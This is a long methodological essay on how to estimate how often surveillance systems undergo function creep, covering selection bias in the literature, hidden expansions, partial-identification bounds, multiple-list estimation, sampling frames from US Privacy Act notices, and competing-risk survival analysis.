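Scholars could correct for bias in news coverage by studying the systems that reporters ignore. Those in surveillance studies, an interdisciplinary field centred in sociology, have often complained that the field does too little of this work. McQuade (2018) collects several of these complaints in *Windows into the Soul or the Clouded Glass of Surveillance Studies*. In 2007 the sociologist Elia Zureik described the field as "heavy on theorizing and light on empirical research". That same year, Gary Marx found much of its work "conceptually undernourished, non-cumulative, and non-explanatory". He also noted how little quantitative data there was on the frequency of abuses, which would be close to a base rate for expansions.

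In a passage that McQuade quotes, Kirstie Ball and Kevin Haggerty, two leading figures in the field, criticized its undercurrent of "technocentric gloom". They said this was often combined with a "theme of progression", meaning repeated suggestions that surveillance is expanding and intensifying.

If surveillance really is spreading, accurate scholars will write a good deal about its spread, so a gloomy literature is not necessarily wrong. But expecting systems to grow can affect which ones scholars study, because they may regard a system that has stayed the same as merely early in its development. Careful empirical work on ordinary systems could correct that assumption, but Zureik and Marx found such work lacking.

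In a review of Marx's later book, *Windows into the Soul*, McQuade accuses him of failing a test that Marx himself had set. Marx had interviewed more than four hundred people, but he made little systematic use of the interviews and relied instead on invented case studies, including one about a movement of parents who want technology to help them watch their children. Marx defended the stories by saying that the events in them could happen. Invented cases can clarify a concept, but they can't be used to estimate how often anything happens.

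Ten years after those complaints, Bøge and Lauritsen wrote that scholars rarely study creep empirically and use the idea mainly to criticise the unchecked spread of surveillance. In *Seeing Surveillance*, Fussey (2022) looked back on twenty years of the field's journal, *Surveillance & Society*. He was more positive about the field's achievements, but still listed robust empirical evidence of outcomes as one of three things vital to its future. He also worried that new products reach the market so quickly that academics feel pressed to produce "hot takes", which tend to describe a technology without establishing what it does in practice.

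These critics work in the field or close to it, and had no obvious motive to belittle it. Still, their judgements are general, and none of them counted how many published studies describe a system that stayed narrow. A researcher could do this fairly easily by taking every article on function creep from a single year, listing the systems each one discusses, and recording what happened to them. The result would show how far the literature leans towards systems that expanded, though it would not give the rate of expansion.

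### What "well-documented" rests on

In July 2026, *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* called function creep a "well-documented pattern" and cited four works. One is the article in which Koops chose "well-referenced" instead of well-known. Two are by Daniel Solove (2004 and 2011) and one is by Neil Richards (2015), both legal scholars.

Koops reached his definition by comparing function creep with similar ideas, such as slippery slopes and ratchet effects, and he mentions no count of systems in his abstract. Solove and Richards discuss examples of surveillance at length, but they write about what privacy is for and how the law should protect it, not about how often monitoring systems change their purpose. Together, the four references provide a definition, a number of troubling cases and some strong arguments, but they do not show how many powers to trace serious criminals have stayed confined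 to serious crime.

The loose citation does little harm in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, which uses it to argue for an independent oversight body, regular reviews with expiry dates, and published statistics on how often the authorities trace someone. That argument requires only that creep be a real possibility, which one solid case would establish. The citation would do harm if someone later cited the paper as further documentation in an argument about how *often* creep happens.

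*Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of how European authorities screen airline booking records by algorithm, also describes the screening system as "vulnerable to function creep" and gives three references. "Vulnerable" is the more careful word, since it means only that expansion could happen. The study explains that a screening system with a very low error rate will still flag far more innocent passengers than terrorists, because the base rate of terrorists among passengers is so low. A list of systems that expanded cannot show how common expansion is, because it omits the systems that didn't, just as a list of terrorists who had flown cannot show what share of passengers are terrorists.

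### Expansions that stay hidden

The argument so far suggests that the record overrepresents expansions. But it may also miss some, because officials who stretch a power have reasons to keep quiet about it, and some can do so for a long time.

The National Security Agency's collection of American phone records is a well-documented example. A secret court first approved the bulk collection under the 2001 law in May 2006. The public learned of it seven years later, in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. A researcher in 2011 who listed the surveillance powers of the previous decade and looked up what officials had done with each would have found no public confirmation of the phone records programme, which was by then five years old.

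Judges on the secret court renewed the programme about every three months, so even if outsiders had been able to read the orders, they would have seen judges certifying that the agency was obeying the law. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized the programme. Most of this counts as expansion of coverage under the coding scheme, because the agency was still looking for terrorists but had extended its search to nearly everyone's calls. The same secrecy could have hidden a new purpose for just as long.

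Local police can be secretive too. Dozens of American police departments used cell-site simulators with little public knowledge. These devices imitate a phone mast so that nearby phones connect to them. Manufacturers sometimes require police to sign a nondisclosure agreement before buying their equipment. *Visible Policing*, a law review article, argues that changes in how American courts interpret constitutional limits on searches have let police carry out more surveillance without scrutiny from judges or the public. A criminal trial is one of the few occasions on which police have to explain how they found someone. If they never have to explain it in court, the record loses one of its main sources of evidence.

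Sometimes even the people in charge don't know about an expansion. Police in New Zealand tried out Clearview AI, a face recognition product, without consulting the police commissioner's office. The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, reported that the commissioner, Andrew Coster, then ordered a stocktake of surveillance technologies. A researcher who had surveyed police chiefs before then might have received an honest but wrong answer. A stocktake is much closer to what a count requires, since it can list technologies that nobody has complained about, but this one was ordered only after an embarrassing discovery.

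*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a Chinese scheme whose design can make expansion hard to detect. The scheme links each AI agent to a verified person or company and splits the information between two government agencies. One agency knows who the person is, and the other knows which agents belong to the person's pseudonym. An investigator who wants a name has to compel both agencies to disclose what they know. Neither agency learns that anyone was identified, and nobody notifies the person. Each agency keeps its own log, and no record combines the two.

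If investigators in such a system moved on from fraud to unpaid fines, each agency would receive requests that looked legally valid, and the people traced would not know they had been traced. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* acknowledges that detecting systematic abuse would depend on an outside body with the power to demand both logs. It also publishes, before the system's launch, the questions that a later version will answer, including unfavourable ones, so that the operators cannot choose which results to report after seeing them. This is a good safeguard against selective reporting, but it is limited because some operating figures are government data that the operators cannot disclose in an academic publication.

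The number of known expansions also depends on how many people are looking for them. Fussey accused the British government of trying to dismantle what little oversight of surveillance there was in England and Wales. If a government abolishes the office that investigates police databases, the number of recorded expansions may well fall even though the police keep expanding the databases' uses at the same rate or faster.

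### Which way the record leans

Selective reporting and secrecy do not simply cancel out, because they affect different kinds of evidence. A critic's list of published cases contains hardly any systems that stayed narrow. Secrecy keeps some expansions off the list, but nearly every case left is still an expansion. Anyone who calculated an expansion rate from such a list would get close to 100 percent, which is too high unless almost every system does expand.

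Suppose a researcher starts from a complete register of systems, searches for reports of new uses, and assumes that every system without a report stayed narrow. The register deals with the first problem, but systems whose expansion went unreported are counted as having kept to their purpose. The resulting rate is too low, unless the researcher also mistakes many harmless changes for new purposes.

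Audits can bias the record in either direction. A clean audit is one of the few documents that record that a system stayed within its purpose, so where inspectors publish a report on every database each year, systems that did so may be better documented than those that expanded. Some of the clean reports will be mistaken, as the secret court's approvals were. A collection of cases drawn from inspectors' reports could therefore understate the rate of expansion, while one drawn from newspapers overstated it for the same databases.

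A claim about the direction of the bias needs evidence about the particular record it concerns. A researcher could take a register of systems, establish what happened to each through interviews, court files and requests for official documents, and then check what share of the expanded systems, and what share of those that stayed narrow, had already appeared in the news or the academic literature. These shares are estimates of the probability that each kind of system gets recorded. A critic who calls the known cases the tip of an iceberg is guessing that the first share is small, and a supporter of a new system who replies that people hear only about the bad ones is guessing that the second is even smaller. The check would miss expansions that stayed hidden from the researcher, which would probably make expansions look better reported than they are.

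## How large an error could selective recording produce?

Like writers on function creep, political scientists who compare countries have long chosen their cases by outcome. To explain revolutions they study countries that had one, and to explain rapid growth they study countries that grew rapidly. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, used a wider set of cases or years to test three well-known arguments built this way.

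The first was about trade unions. Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew fast while their governments tightly controlled workers, and many scholars concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or state-controlled or workers faced severe violence. She compared the scores with growth in income per head between 1960 and 1982. In seven East Asian countries, the scores accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. Governments in slow-growing countries had repressed labour just as often, and across the developing world the scores accounted for 7 percent of the variation. Growth was if anything slightly lower where repression was higher.

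Theda Skocpol had argued, mainly from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that foreign military threats set off the events that lead to revolution. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that in her view had the social structure the theory requires. She measured threat by defeat in war followed by invasion or loss of territory. Seven such defeats led to no revolution within 20 years. Two revolutions happened without a recent defeat, and only Bolivia's, in 1952, followed one. The third argument, Albert Hirschman's, was that Chileans might in time learn to control inflation. His data stopped in 1961, after two years of unusually low inflation, and the rate soon climbed again.

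In *Insights and Pitfalls*, Collier and Mahoney (1996) criticised all three of Geddes's tests. Skocpol had limited her theory to wealthy agrarian states with no colonial past, which rules out every country in Geddes's sample. Hirschman had allowed for the possibility that "nothing is resolved", in a sentence that Geddes left out when she quoted him. In the labour test, selecting only fast-growing countries should usually make a real link look weaker, because growth varies less among them. Geddes found a stronger link in the fast-growing region, so something other than selection bias probably explains the difference, perhaps different causes in different places. These objections weaken Geddes's tests more than her general warning, which Collier and Mahoney share.

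Selection bias can distort explanations of function creep. A writer who studies five systems that expanded may find that all five had vaguely worded founding laws and conclude that vague wording leads to expansion. That may be right, but the writer also has to check systems that stayed narrow. If their laws were equally vague, the wording doesn't explain why the five expanded.

### What cases chosen by outcome can show

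Collier and Mahoney defend studies that look only at cases where something happened, provided that people don't conclude too much from them. Close study of one or two cases can turn up a new explanation. The Danish burglary work did this, since few people would have guessed that police could get around a list of permitted crimes by storing the traces and leaving out the suspects.

Such cases can also rule out explanations. The Singapore case refutes the claim that systems expand only after a legislature passes a new law, because the police there relied on a power they already had. Researchers can also ask counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened if Singapore's government had excluded police use from the start, though the answers will involve some guesswork.

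Geddes called studies of this kind ideal for working out how something comes about, and objected only to using them to test the theories they suggest. Collier and Mahoney concluded that studying each case in more detail could not overcome selection bias.

A large number of cases can still be very persuasive. In 1989, Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal criticized research on military deterrence, which consisted almost entirely of cases where deterrence had failed. "The cumulative impression is overwhelming, and the mind tends to succumb", they wrote, in a passage quoted by Collier and Mahoney. Someone who has read fifty articles on function creep is in much the same position.

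### From recorded odds to true odds

Some records are less one-sided than a critic's list and contain many expansions along with a few systems that stayed narrow. For these records, we can work out how large the error could be.

The calculation is easiest with *odds*, the number of systems that expanded divided by the number that did not. A rate of 30 percent corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Take *N* systems, of which a share *p* expanded. Let *a* be the recording probability for a system that expanded, and *b* the recording probability for one that did not. On average, the record will contain *N* × *p* × *a* expansions and *N* × (1 − *p*) × *b* systems that stayed narrow. Divide the first number by the second, and *N* cancels:

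recorded odds = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × (*a* ÷ *b*)

The part in square brackets is the true odds, so

true odds = recorded odds ÷ (*a* ÷ *b*)

Suppose that 60 of 200 surveillance systems, or 30 percent, expand their purpose. Journalists and scholars record 60 percent of the expansions but only 5 percent of the other systems. The record then contains 36 systems that expanded and 7 that did not, so anyone who takes it at face value will conclude that 84 percent of systems expand. Expansions were 12 times as likely to be recorded. Dividing the recorded odds of 36 to 7, or about 5.1, by 12 corrects for this and gives odds of 0.43, which correspond to the true rate of 30 percent.

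Selective recording can also make expansion look rarer than it is. Suppose 60 percent of the 200 systems expand, but officials conceal most of the expansions, and much of the record comes from inspectors who publish a report whenever they find nothing wrong. If 20 percent of the expansions and 40 percent of the narrow systems get recorded, the record contains 24 expansions and 32 narrow systems. That is an expansion rate of 43 percent, which wrongly suggests that most systems do not expand. Dividing the recorded odds of 0.75 by the ratio of the two recording rates, one half, gives the true odds of 1.5, or 60 percent.

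Very different true rates can therefore produce the same recorded figure, as shown below for the record of 36 expansions and 7 narrow systems.

| Ratio of recording probabilities (*a* ÷ *b*) | True rate of expansion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91 percent |
| 1 | 84 percent |
| 2 | 72 percent |
| 5 | 51 percent |
| 12 | 30 percent |
| 50 | 9 percent |

With this record, the claim that surveillance systems usually expand would be true if the ratio were 5 and false if it were 6.

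For a true rate of one in ten to look like nine in ten, writers would have to be 81 times as likely to record a system that expanded as one that stayed narrow. This would happen if, for example, they recorded 40.5 percent of expansions and 0.5 percent of the systems that stayed narrow. A ratio of that size is hard to rule out, because few people write articles about a database that is still used only for its original purpose.

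Because the error depends only on the ratio, better reporting of expansions can make it worse. If a new watchdog doubled the share of expansions that get recorded and the recording of other cases stayed the same, the recorded odds of expansion would double while the true odds stayed the same. The record would be more useful for learning what can go wrong, but more misleading as a basis for estimating a rate.

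The formula also describes averages, and small records vary by chance. With a recording probability of 5 percent, 140 narrow systems will produce 7 entries on average, but they could easily produce 4 or 10. With 36 recorded expansions and a ratio of 12, 4 entries would give an estimate of 43 percent and 10 would give 23 percent. A researcher who knew the exact ratio could therefore still miss the true rate by a wide margin.

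If a critic's list includes no systems that kept to their original purpose, it can't be corrected to give the true rate of expansion. The recorded odds of expansion are infinite, and any true rate above zero could have produced the list.

To use the formula on a real record, a researcher needs to know the ratio, which nobody seems to have measured for surveillance systems. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that, in any data set where the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, researchers generally can't work out that chance from the observed cases alone, because the missing outcomes are unknown. Measuring the ratio would therefore require investigating systems that the literature left out.

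### Bounds that need no guess about the ratio

A researcher who has a full register of the 200 systems can work out the lowest and highest possible expansion rates without knowing the ratio. The record shows that 36 systems expanded and 7 did not, which leaves 157 with unknown outcomes. The rate is 18 percent (36 in 200) if none of the 157 expanded, and 96.5 percent (193 in 200) if all of them did.

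The economist Charles Manski developed this way of reasoning, now called *partial identification* because the data narrow the answer down without settling it. *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the rule for an event's rate when some outcomes are missing. The lowest possible rate is the share of all cases in which the event is known to have happened, and the highest is that share plus the share of cases with missing outcomes. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that economists call these *worst-case bounds* because they require no assumptions about the missing cases.

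The gap between the two bounds equals the share of cases with missing outcomes, here 157 of 200, or 78.5 percentage points. Finding the outcomes of ten of those 157 cases will narrow the gap by five points, whatever they are, but studying the 36 known expansions more closely will not narrow it.

Many researchers would get a single figure by assuming that the missing outcomes resemble the known ones, which statisticians call *missing at random*. In this example, the assumption means a ratio of 1 and gives 84 percent again. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that the assumption is rarely credible when researchers merely observe a population. It is certainly not credible for function creep, because an expansion is often the reason anyone wrote about the system.

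The range from 18 to 96.5 percent is too wide to support a forecast. It does show that neither a critic who says "nearly always" nor a supporter who says "hardly ever" can justify that claim from this record without assuming something about the other 157 systems. The statistician William Cochran helped to propose some related calculations for surveys in 1954, but by 1977 he thought the maximum errors they produced were too large to be of use. Manski answers this kind of objection by saying that if the range is wide, researchers should admit that they cannot draw the conclusion they wanted, and that seems right here.

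A researcher can narrow the range by adding assumptions, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less believable, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. For example, if the researcher assumes that expansions are at least as likely to be recorded as narrow systems, the upper bound falls from 96.5 to 84 percent. This assumption would be reasonable for a record drawn from newspapers, but much less so for one drawn from inspectors' reports. If the researcher also assumes that the ratio is no higher than 12, the lower bound rises from 18 to 30 percent, but the record contains no evidence for choosing 12 rather than 20 as the limit.

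It would be better for the researcher to pick 40 of the 157 systems at random and find out what happened to each. If 6 of the 40 had expanded, or 15 percent, that would suggest about 24 expansions among the 157. Adding the 36 already known gives 60, or 30 percent of the 200. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate would probably be between about 23 and 41 percent, a large improvement for 40 investigations. The estimate would be weaker if the researcher could not determine what happened to some of the systems. If 10 of the 40 stayed unresolved, the worst-case range for those systems alone would add about 20 points of uncertainty.

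Worst-case bounds require a complete register of systems and correct information about those whose outcomes are treated as known. Nobody has such a register for surveillance systems in general, but one could be compiled for some groups, such as the 54 countries where Freedom House found contact tracing or quarantine apps. If Singapore's expansion were the only established outcome, the bounds for those countries would be 2 to 100 percent.

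Guaranteeing that the recorded outcomes are correct is harder, because officials may have secretly used a system recorded as narrow for something else. If all 7 systems recorded as narrow could have been misclassified in this way, the upper bound returns to 100 percent.

### Estimating the expansions that nobody recorded

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They net some, mark them and put them back. Later they net a second batch and check what share is marked. If few are, there must be many fish in the lake.

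Two lists of expansions can serve as the two catches. If one researcher finds 30 expansions in newspapers, another finds 24 in court files, and 12 appear on both lists, then the court files contain 40 percent of the expansions reported in newspapers. If they also contain 40 percent of *all* expansions, the total is 60, because 24 is 40 percent of 60. The two lists together contain 42 different expansions, so about 18 are on neither.

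The general formula is the length of the first list times the length of the second, divided by the overlap. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group uses this method to count killings in wars, and its guide *Multiple Systems Estimation* sets out four conditions for it.

The first is that the population must not change while people are compiling the lists, which a researcher can arrange by counting only expansions from a fixed period that has ended. The second is that the researcher must correctly match cases across the lists, which takes care because a newspaper may report "police access to travel data" where a court file names one search on one day. The other two are much harder to satisfy. The third is that every case must have the same chance of getting onto a given list, and the fourth is that appearing on one list must not affect the chance of appearing on the other.

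Copying breaks the fourth condition. Suppose that there are 60 expansions and the second researcher starts from the newspaper list. The second list still has 24 entries, but 18 of them are also on the first. The formula gives 30 times 24 divided by 18, or 40. This implies that only 4 expansions are missing from both lists, when the real number is 24. If the second researcher copied all 24 entries from the first list, the estimate would be 30, which would imply that the newspapers had missed nothing.

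Lists can overlap too much even if their compilers never communicate. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by planned or unplanned communication between lists from dependence caused by the events themselves or the people who report them. For example, reporters, lawyers and scholars will independently take an interest in a minister's broken promise, but they may all overlook a quiet transfer of data to a statistics office.

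### What happened with lists of killings

*Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict* (Price and Ball, 2014) compares four lists of people killed in the Syrian governorate of Tartus. All four had a sharp peak in May 2013, when a massacre reportedly occurred in the town of Banias. Three of them contained few deaths before or after, so anyone who relied on those three would have concluded that the area was otherwise fairly quiet. The fourth list showed killings increasing month after month for a year beforehand. Price and Ball warn against treating even that list as complete, because the number of deaths it missed can't be determined from the list itself.

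Price and Ball found a related pattern in Iraq Body Count, a database of violent deaths compiled largely from media reports. Nearly a third of the incidents with a single victim had only one source and almost none had three or more, while incidents with many victims tended to have several. They also describe an earlier study in which Carpenter and colleagues compared the database with American military records. About 94 percent of incidents with 20 or more deaths appeared to be in both, compared with 17 percent of single killings.

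Severity could have the same effect on records of function creep. If nearly every source covers expansions that send people to prison and hardly any cover trivial ones, the lists will overlap heavily on the serious cases. A two-list estimate of the total will then be too low, and the typical expansion will look more serious than it is. Adding a third list from the same newspapers would not help. Price and Ball found that the media sources in Iraq seemed to share biases, so extra data repeated the error and sometimes amplified it.

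The error can be considerable. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics used two official lists to estimate how many people the American police killed in 2003 to 2009 and 2011. Both lists included 1,681 of the deaths, while 1,939 were only on the first and 1,704 only on the second. Assuming the lists were independent, the bureau estimated that there were 7,427 deaths, of which 2,103 were on neither list. Lum and Ball (2015), in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*, thought independence implausible because 26 states had relied entirely on public media to identify deaths for one of the lists, and a death reported in the media was probably more likely to be on the other list too.

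Lum and Ball explain that two lists are not enough to estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other, because they provide three numbers (the deaths on both, on the first only and on the second only) and the calculation has four unknowns. They therefore used data from Colombia, Kosovo, Guatemala, Sierra Leone and Syria, where researchers had three or more lists of killings and could estimate the dependence between each pair. In all five countries, most pairs overlapped more than independent lists would. Applying the same degree of dependence to the American lists raised the estimate to about 10,000 deaths, with almost half of them on neither list. This result depends on the American lists resembling the foreign ones, which is debatable, although results from the five countries were similar.

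With three lists, a researcher can estimate the dependence between pairs directly, but the results are very uncertain when the numbers are small. *Deaths, injuries and detentions during civil demonstrations in Sudan* used three lists together containing 69 protest deaths up to the end of February 2019. One statistical model estimated that 1 death was missing from all three lists. Another, which assumed different links between the lists, estimated 16. The combined estimate was 6, with a plausible range from 2 to 31. Lists of function creep cases are likely to be about this small. Two lists can occasionally be enough, as HRDAG says they were for the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia, where several lists matched almost perfectly and there was little left to estimate.

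Nobody seems to have tried any of this for surveillance systems. A researcher would need at least two, and preferably three, lists of expansions from sources that don't draw on one another. The academic literature would be a poor source because scholars often take their cases from the press. Court files and replies to requests for official documents would be better, if the researcher selected them without first checking the news. The result would be only a number of expansions, and calculating a rate would still require the denominator.

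Comparing the lists would still miss any expansion that officials hide from reporters, courts and auditors alike, because it could not appear on any list or affect the overlap between them. Before the 2013 leak, the National Security Agency's bulk collection of phone records was nearly such a case.

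## Which systems belong in the count, and how long must they be watched?

The United States had no revolution in 1900, but a scholar of revolutions would learn little by asking why not. History contains millions of such *negative cases*, in which the outcome under study did not happen, so researchers have to choose which to include. Mahoney and Goertz (2004), in *The Possibility Principle*, advise them to "select only negative cases where the outcome of interest is possible".

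The denominator of an expansion rate needs a similar limit. Without one, a supporter of a new monitoring scheme could bring the rate close to zero by adding systems that governments announced but never switched on. An analyst could just as easily push the rate too high by treating a system that was unlikely to expand as one that could not. *Appendix F*, a note on case selection for a study with probabilistic hypotheses, warns that the principle is less useful for that kind of theory. A base rate is a probability, so a system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of expanding belongs in the denominator as much as a system with an even chance.

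A street camera that counts pedestrians and stores no images can still be put to other uses, though less easily than one that keeps an archive. Police can't search last month's footage, but they could use the live picture for something else or have the software changed so that it starts recording.

A legal ban on sharing data doesn't make expansion impossible, because legislatures can lift bans, as Britain's Parliament did when it let police keep DNA from people who were never convicted.

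Excluding systems that nobody wanted to reuse can bias the count, because a coder will usually infer the lack of interest from the lack of reuse, and so remove systems because of their outcome. Demand can also appear suddenly. Danish police had little reason to want burglars' DNA in a database until a laboratory could extract it from a cigarette end.

All three systems should therefore stay in. A workable rule is to exclude a system only if it could not have expanded even with willing officials and a cooperative legislature. That judgment should be based on documents written at the system's launch. This rule excludes systems that never operated and those whose founding purpose was too broad to exceed.

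Excluding systems because their design seems to rule out expansion can badly distort the results. Suppose 20 systems keep their data in a central database and 10 of them expand, while another 20 keep the data on people's own devices and 2 of those expand. The overall rate is 30 percent (12 of 40), and the device-based design cuts the rate from 50 percent to 10. If a researcher drops the 18 device-based systems that stayed narrow, on the grounds that they "could not" have expanded, the overall rate rises to 55 percent (12 of 22). The only device-based systems left are the two that expanded, so the safer design appears to fail every time. The researcher could legitimately study central databases alone, but would have to leave out all 20 device-based systems, including the two that expanded, and apply the resulting 50 percent only to proposals with a central database.

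### Where a list of systems could come from

A count also needs a *sampling frame*, a list of systems drawn up without regard to what later happened to them. One of the best available comes from the US Privacy Act of 1974, which requires federal agencies to publish a notice for every *system of records*, a group of records about individuals that staff look up by name or another personal identifier. Agencies had 6,753 of these systems at the end of 1976, according to *Agencies' Implementation of and Compliance With the Privacy Act Can Be Improved* (1978), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

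Each notice states the system's purpose, the people and records it covers, and its "routine uses", as the privacy specialists Barnes and Bernstein (2026) explain in *How to Review a Privacy Act System of Records Notice*. Despite its name, a routine use is a disclosure to someone outside the agency, for a purpose compatible with the one for which the agency collected the record.

The notices are useful because agencies have to keep them up to date. *Federal Agency Responsibilities for Review, Reporting, and Publication under the Privacy Act*, from the White House budget office (OMB), requires an agency to publish a revised notice if it changes a system's purpose, covers new kinds of people or records, or adds a routine use that makes the data more widely available. The agency must also publish a notice when it stops maintaining a system, as the Department of Defense (2025) did for six systems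 in a single notice. A researcher could therefore follow every system that began between 2000 and 2005 through its later notices. 18F, a US government technology team, built a searchable database of the notices that anyone can download, although its coverage before 2000 is patchy.

Most of these systems have little to do with surveillance. One Defense Department list, for example, includes the records of the Marine Corps Marathon. GAO's *Privacy Act* (2003) surveyed 25 agencies with a total of 2,400 systems and found that the median system held information on about 3,500 people, and the largest on about 290 million. A researcher would have to select the monitoring systems by a written rule before looking at what became of them, or the result would mostly describe personnel files.

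A new routine use also doesn't prove that anyone used the data in a new way, because it permits a disclosure without requiring one (Barnes and Bernstein, *The "Routine Use" Exception in the Privacy Act of 1974*, 2026). A researcher who counts only actual use can get the date of authorization from the notice, but would need the log of outside disclosures that each agency has to keep to find the date of first use. Some routine uses are hardly expansions. Every agency must add two that let it share information when responding to a data breach, according to *Selective Service Updates Privacy Rules for Data Breaches* (PRIA, 2025), a summary from a site that tracks regulations.

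Some expansions never appear in the notices. The Department of Justice counts as one agency, so the FBI can pass records to colleagues elsewhere in the department who need them for their work. Barnes and Bernstein explain that this work need not be compatible with the reason for collecting the records, and that the agency doesn't have to tell the public or track the disclosure. Agencies also neglect notices they are required to publish. When auditors checked 53 notices for GAO's *Privacy Act System Notices* (1987), 29 needed updating, and agencies had failed to report 12 changes to their systems.

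Other systems fall outside the act. GAO estimated that 11 percent of 730 major information systems held personal information that the act did not protect, most often because staff looked it up by a company's name or something else that did not identify a person. A government file of compute reports, arranged by developer, would probably fall outside the act for the same reason. The act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it leaves out many of the people whom border and intelligence agencies monitor.

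Classified systems are the most serious gap, although some appear in the notices. In July 2025 the Department of Defense's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025) announced a new system for counterintelligence investigations, and the National Security Agency has a notice for its "Operations Records". But a notice may reveal little about what officials do with a system, and the notices did not reveal the agency's bulk collection of phone records. Anyone who calculates a rate from this frame should label it as a rate for unclassified American federal systems.

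The alternatives have different gaps. European law requires organisations to write a data protection impact assessment before they use personal data in ways likely to put people at high risk. These assessments can describe a system's intended purpose in more detail than a notice does, but organisations generally don't have to publish them. They may also never write one for a system they consider low-risk. American agencies write similar privacy impact assessments. GAO found that 24 large agencies generally had policies for producing both these assessments and system notices, so a researcher could compare the two sets of documents to find systems missing from either.

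Statute books would include a compute reporting law from the day it passed, but they miss systems that officials adopt without a new law, such as the face recognition product that New Zealand's police tried out. Procurement records can reveal such purchases, but not software that an agency writes for itself, and secrecy agreements like those covering cell-site simulators may keep some contracts out of view. Procurement records also identify products better than they show what the products are for.

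### Law, database, agency or country?

Suppose one law sets up ten databases and officials put one of them to a new use. The expansion rate is 100 percent if we count laws and 10 percent if we count databases. Larger units have more opportunities to expand, so the rate for countries or agencies will usually be higher than the rate for the databases inside them. If each of the ten databases independently had a 4 percent chance of expanding in a given year, the chance that at least one would expand that year would be about a third.

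Official lists don't settle which systems to count, because OMB gives agencies discretion over what to treat as one system of records. Barnes and Bernstein note that such a system may correspond to one computer system, several or none. Some agencies put several systems into one notice. In GAO's survey, agencies had from 1 to more than 1,000 systems each, a range that must partly reflect how finely each agency divides its files.

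Mergers also complicate the count. The Department of Defense's *System of Record Notices (SORNs)*, a list that includes discontinued systems, shows that the department's finance service had a system for disaster recovery planning until June 2021, when a department-wide system replaced it. A researcher who counted the old system as abolished would stop tracking the records just as they moved to a system with more potential users.

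The unit should match what someone wants to forecast. For a proposed law, the unit is the law and every database that officials keep under it. Coders can still record each database separately, since they will find most of the evidence there. When one system absorbs another, they should follow the data.

### Watching systems for different lengths of time

A hypothetical researcher follows 20 monitoring systems, each from its launch until it expands, the government abolishes it, or the study ends. Six expand, the government abolishes four before they expand, and ten are still running unchanged at the end. The observation periods total 150 *system-years*.

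Dividing 6 by 20 gives 30 percent, but that figure has no time period attached. One of the ten unchanged systems may have run for twenty years and another for eighteen months. Their outcomes are *censored*, meaning that the systems may still expand after observation stops. Calculating the share this way counts eighteen months without a new use as a final result.

A yearly rate avoids this because it counts each system only for the time somebody watched it. Six expansions in 150 system-years is a rate of 0.04, or 4 percent a year. If the rate is constant and nothing else can end a system, the share of systems that expand within ten years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.04 × 10</sup>, or 33 percent.

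But an abolished system can no longer expand, which makes abolition a *competing risk*. The 33 percent figure is calculated as if the four abolished systems had merely dropped out of sight and could still expand. Medical researchers often make this mistake. In *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, Austin, Lee and Fine (2016) estimated how many heart failure patients would die of cardiovascular disease within five years of entering hospital. Their estimate was 43.0 percent when they treated deaths from other causes as censoring, and 36.8 percent when they treated them as a competing risk, since a patient who has died of cancer cannot later die of heart disease.

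With constant rates the correction is short. Let *r* be the yearly rate of expansion and *q* the yearly rate of abolition, here 4 ÷ 150, or about 0.027. The share of systems that expand within *t* years, before anyone abolishes them, is

[*r* ÷ (*r* + *q*)] × (1 − *e*<sup>−(*r* + *q*) × *t*</sup>)

The first part is the fraction of events that are expansions, which is 60 percent in this example. The second is the share of systems that experience either event within *t* years. Over ten years the result is 29 percent.

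| Years since launch | Share expanded if abolition is ignored | Share expanded if abolition competes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 percent | 11 percent |
| 10 | 33 percent | 29 percent |
| 20 | 55 percent | 44 percent |

The last column is the right one for forecasting whether a new law will expand, because the legislature may repeal the law first. The middle column estimates how often systems would expand if every system survived. That estimate assumes that the abolished systems would have been as likely to expand as the others, which the data can't test. Lecture slides from the University of Washington make the same point about patients who die before they develop a disease. If governments tend to abolish systems that are heading for a scandal, the figures in the middle column are too low.

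The difference also matters for judging safeguards. Suppose an expiry clause raises the yearly rate of abolition to 10 percent and does nothing else. The share of systems that expand within ten years falls from 29 to 22 percent, although those that survive are as likely to expand in any given year as before. That may satisfy someone who wants fewer expansions, but someone who wants to know whether the clause makes officials more restrained should compare the yearly rates of expansion among surviving systems.

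The figures in the table depend on the assumption that the risk of expansion stays the same throughout a system's life. The risk may be highest in the first months, when officials are discovering what a new tool can do, as on Bornholm, or it may grow as data accumulate. Six expansions are too few to tell, or even to estimate the average rate precisely, since 6 events in 150 system-years are compatible with any yearly rate from about 1.5 to 8.7 percent. Ignoring abolition, the chance of expansion over ten years could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 58 percent.

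Censoring also helps to explain why old systems dominate the published record. If each system has a 4 percent chance of expanding each year, and again leaving abolition aside, about 32 of 50 systems launched 25 years ago will have expanded by now, compared with about 6 of 50 launched three years ago. The older group would account for more than four-fifths of the known expansions, even though both groups faced the same yearly risk. Scholars also take time to write up cases, as they did with Bornholm. A reader could easily conclude that older laws were worse drafted, or treat the 25-year record of older systems as a forecast for a new system's first few years.

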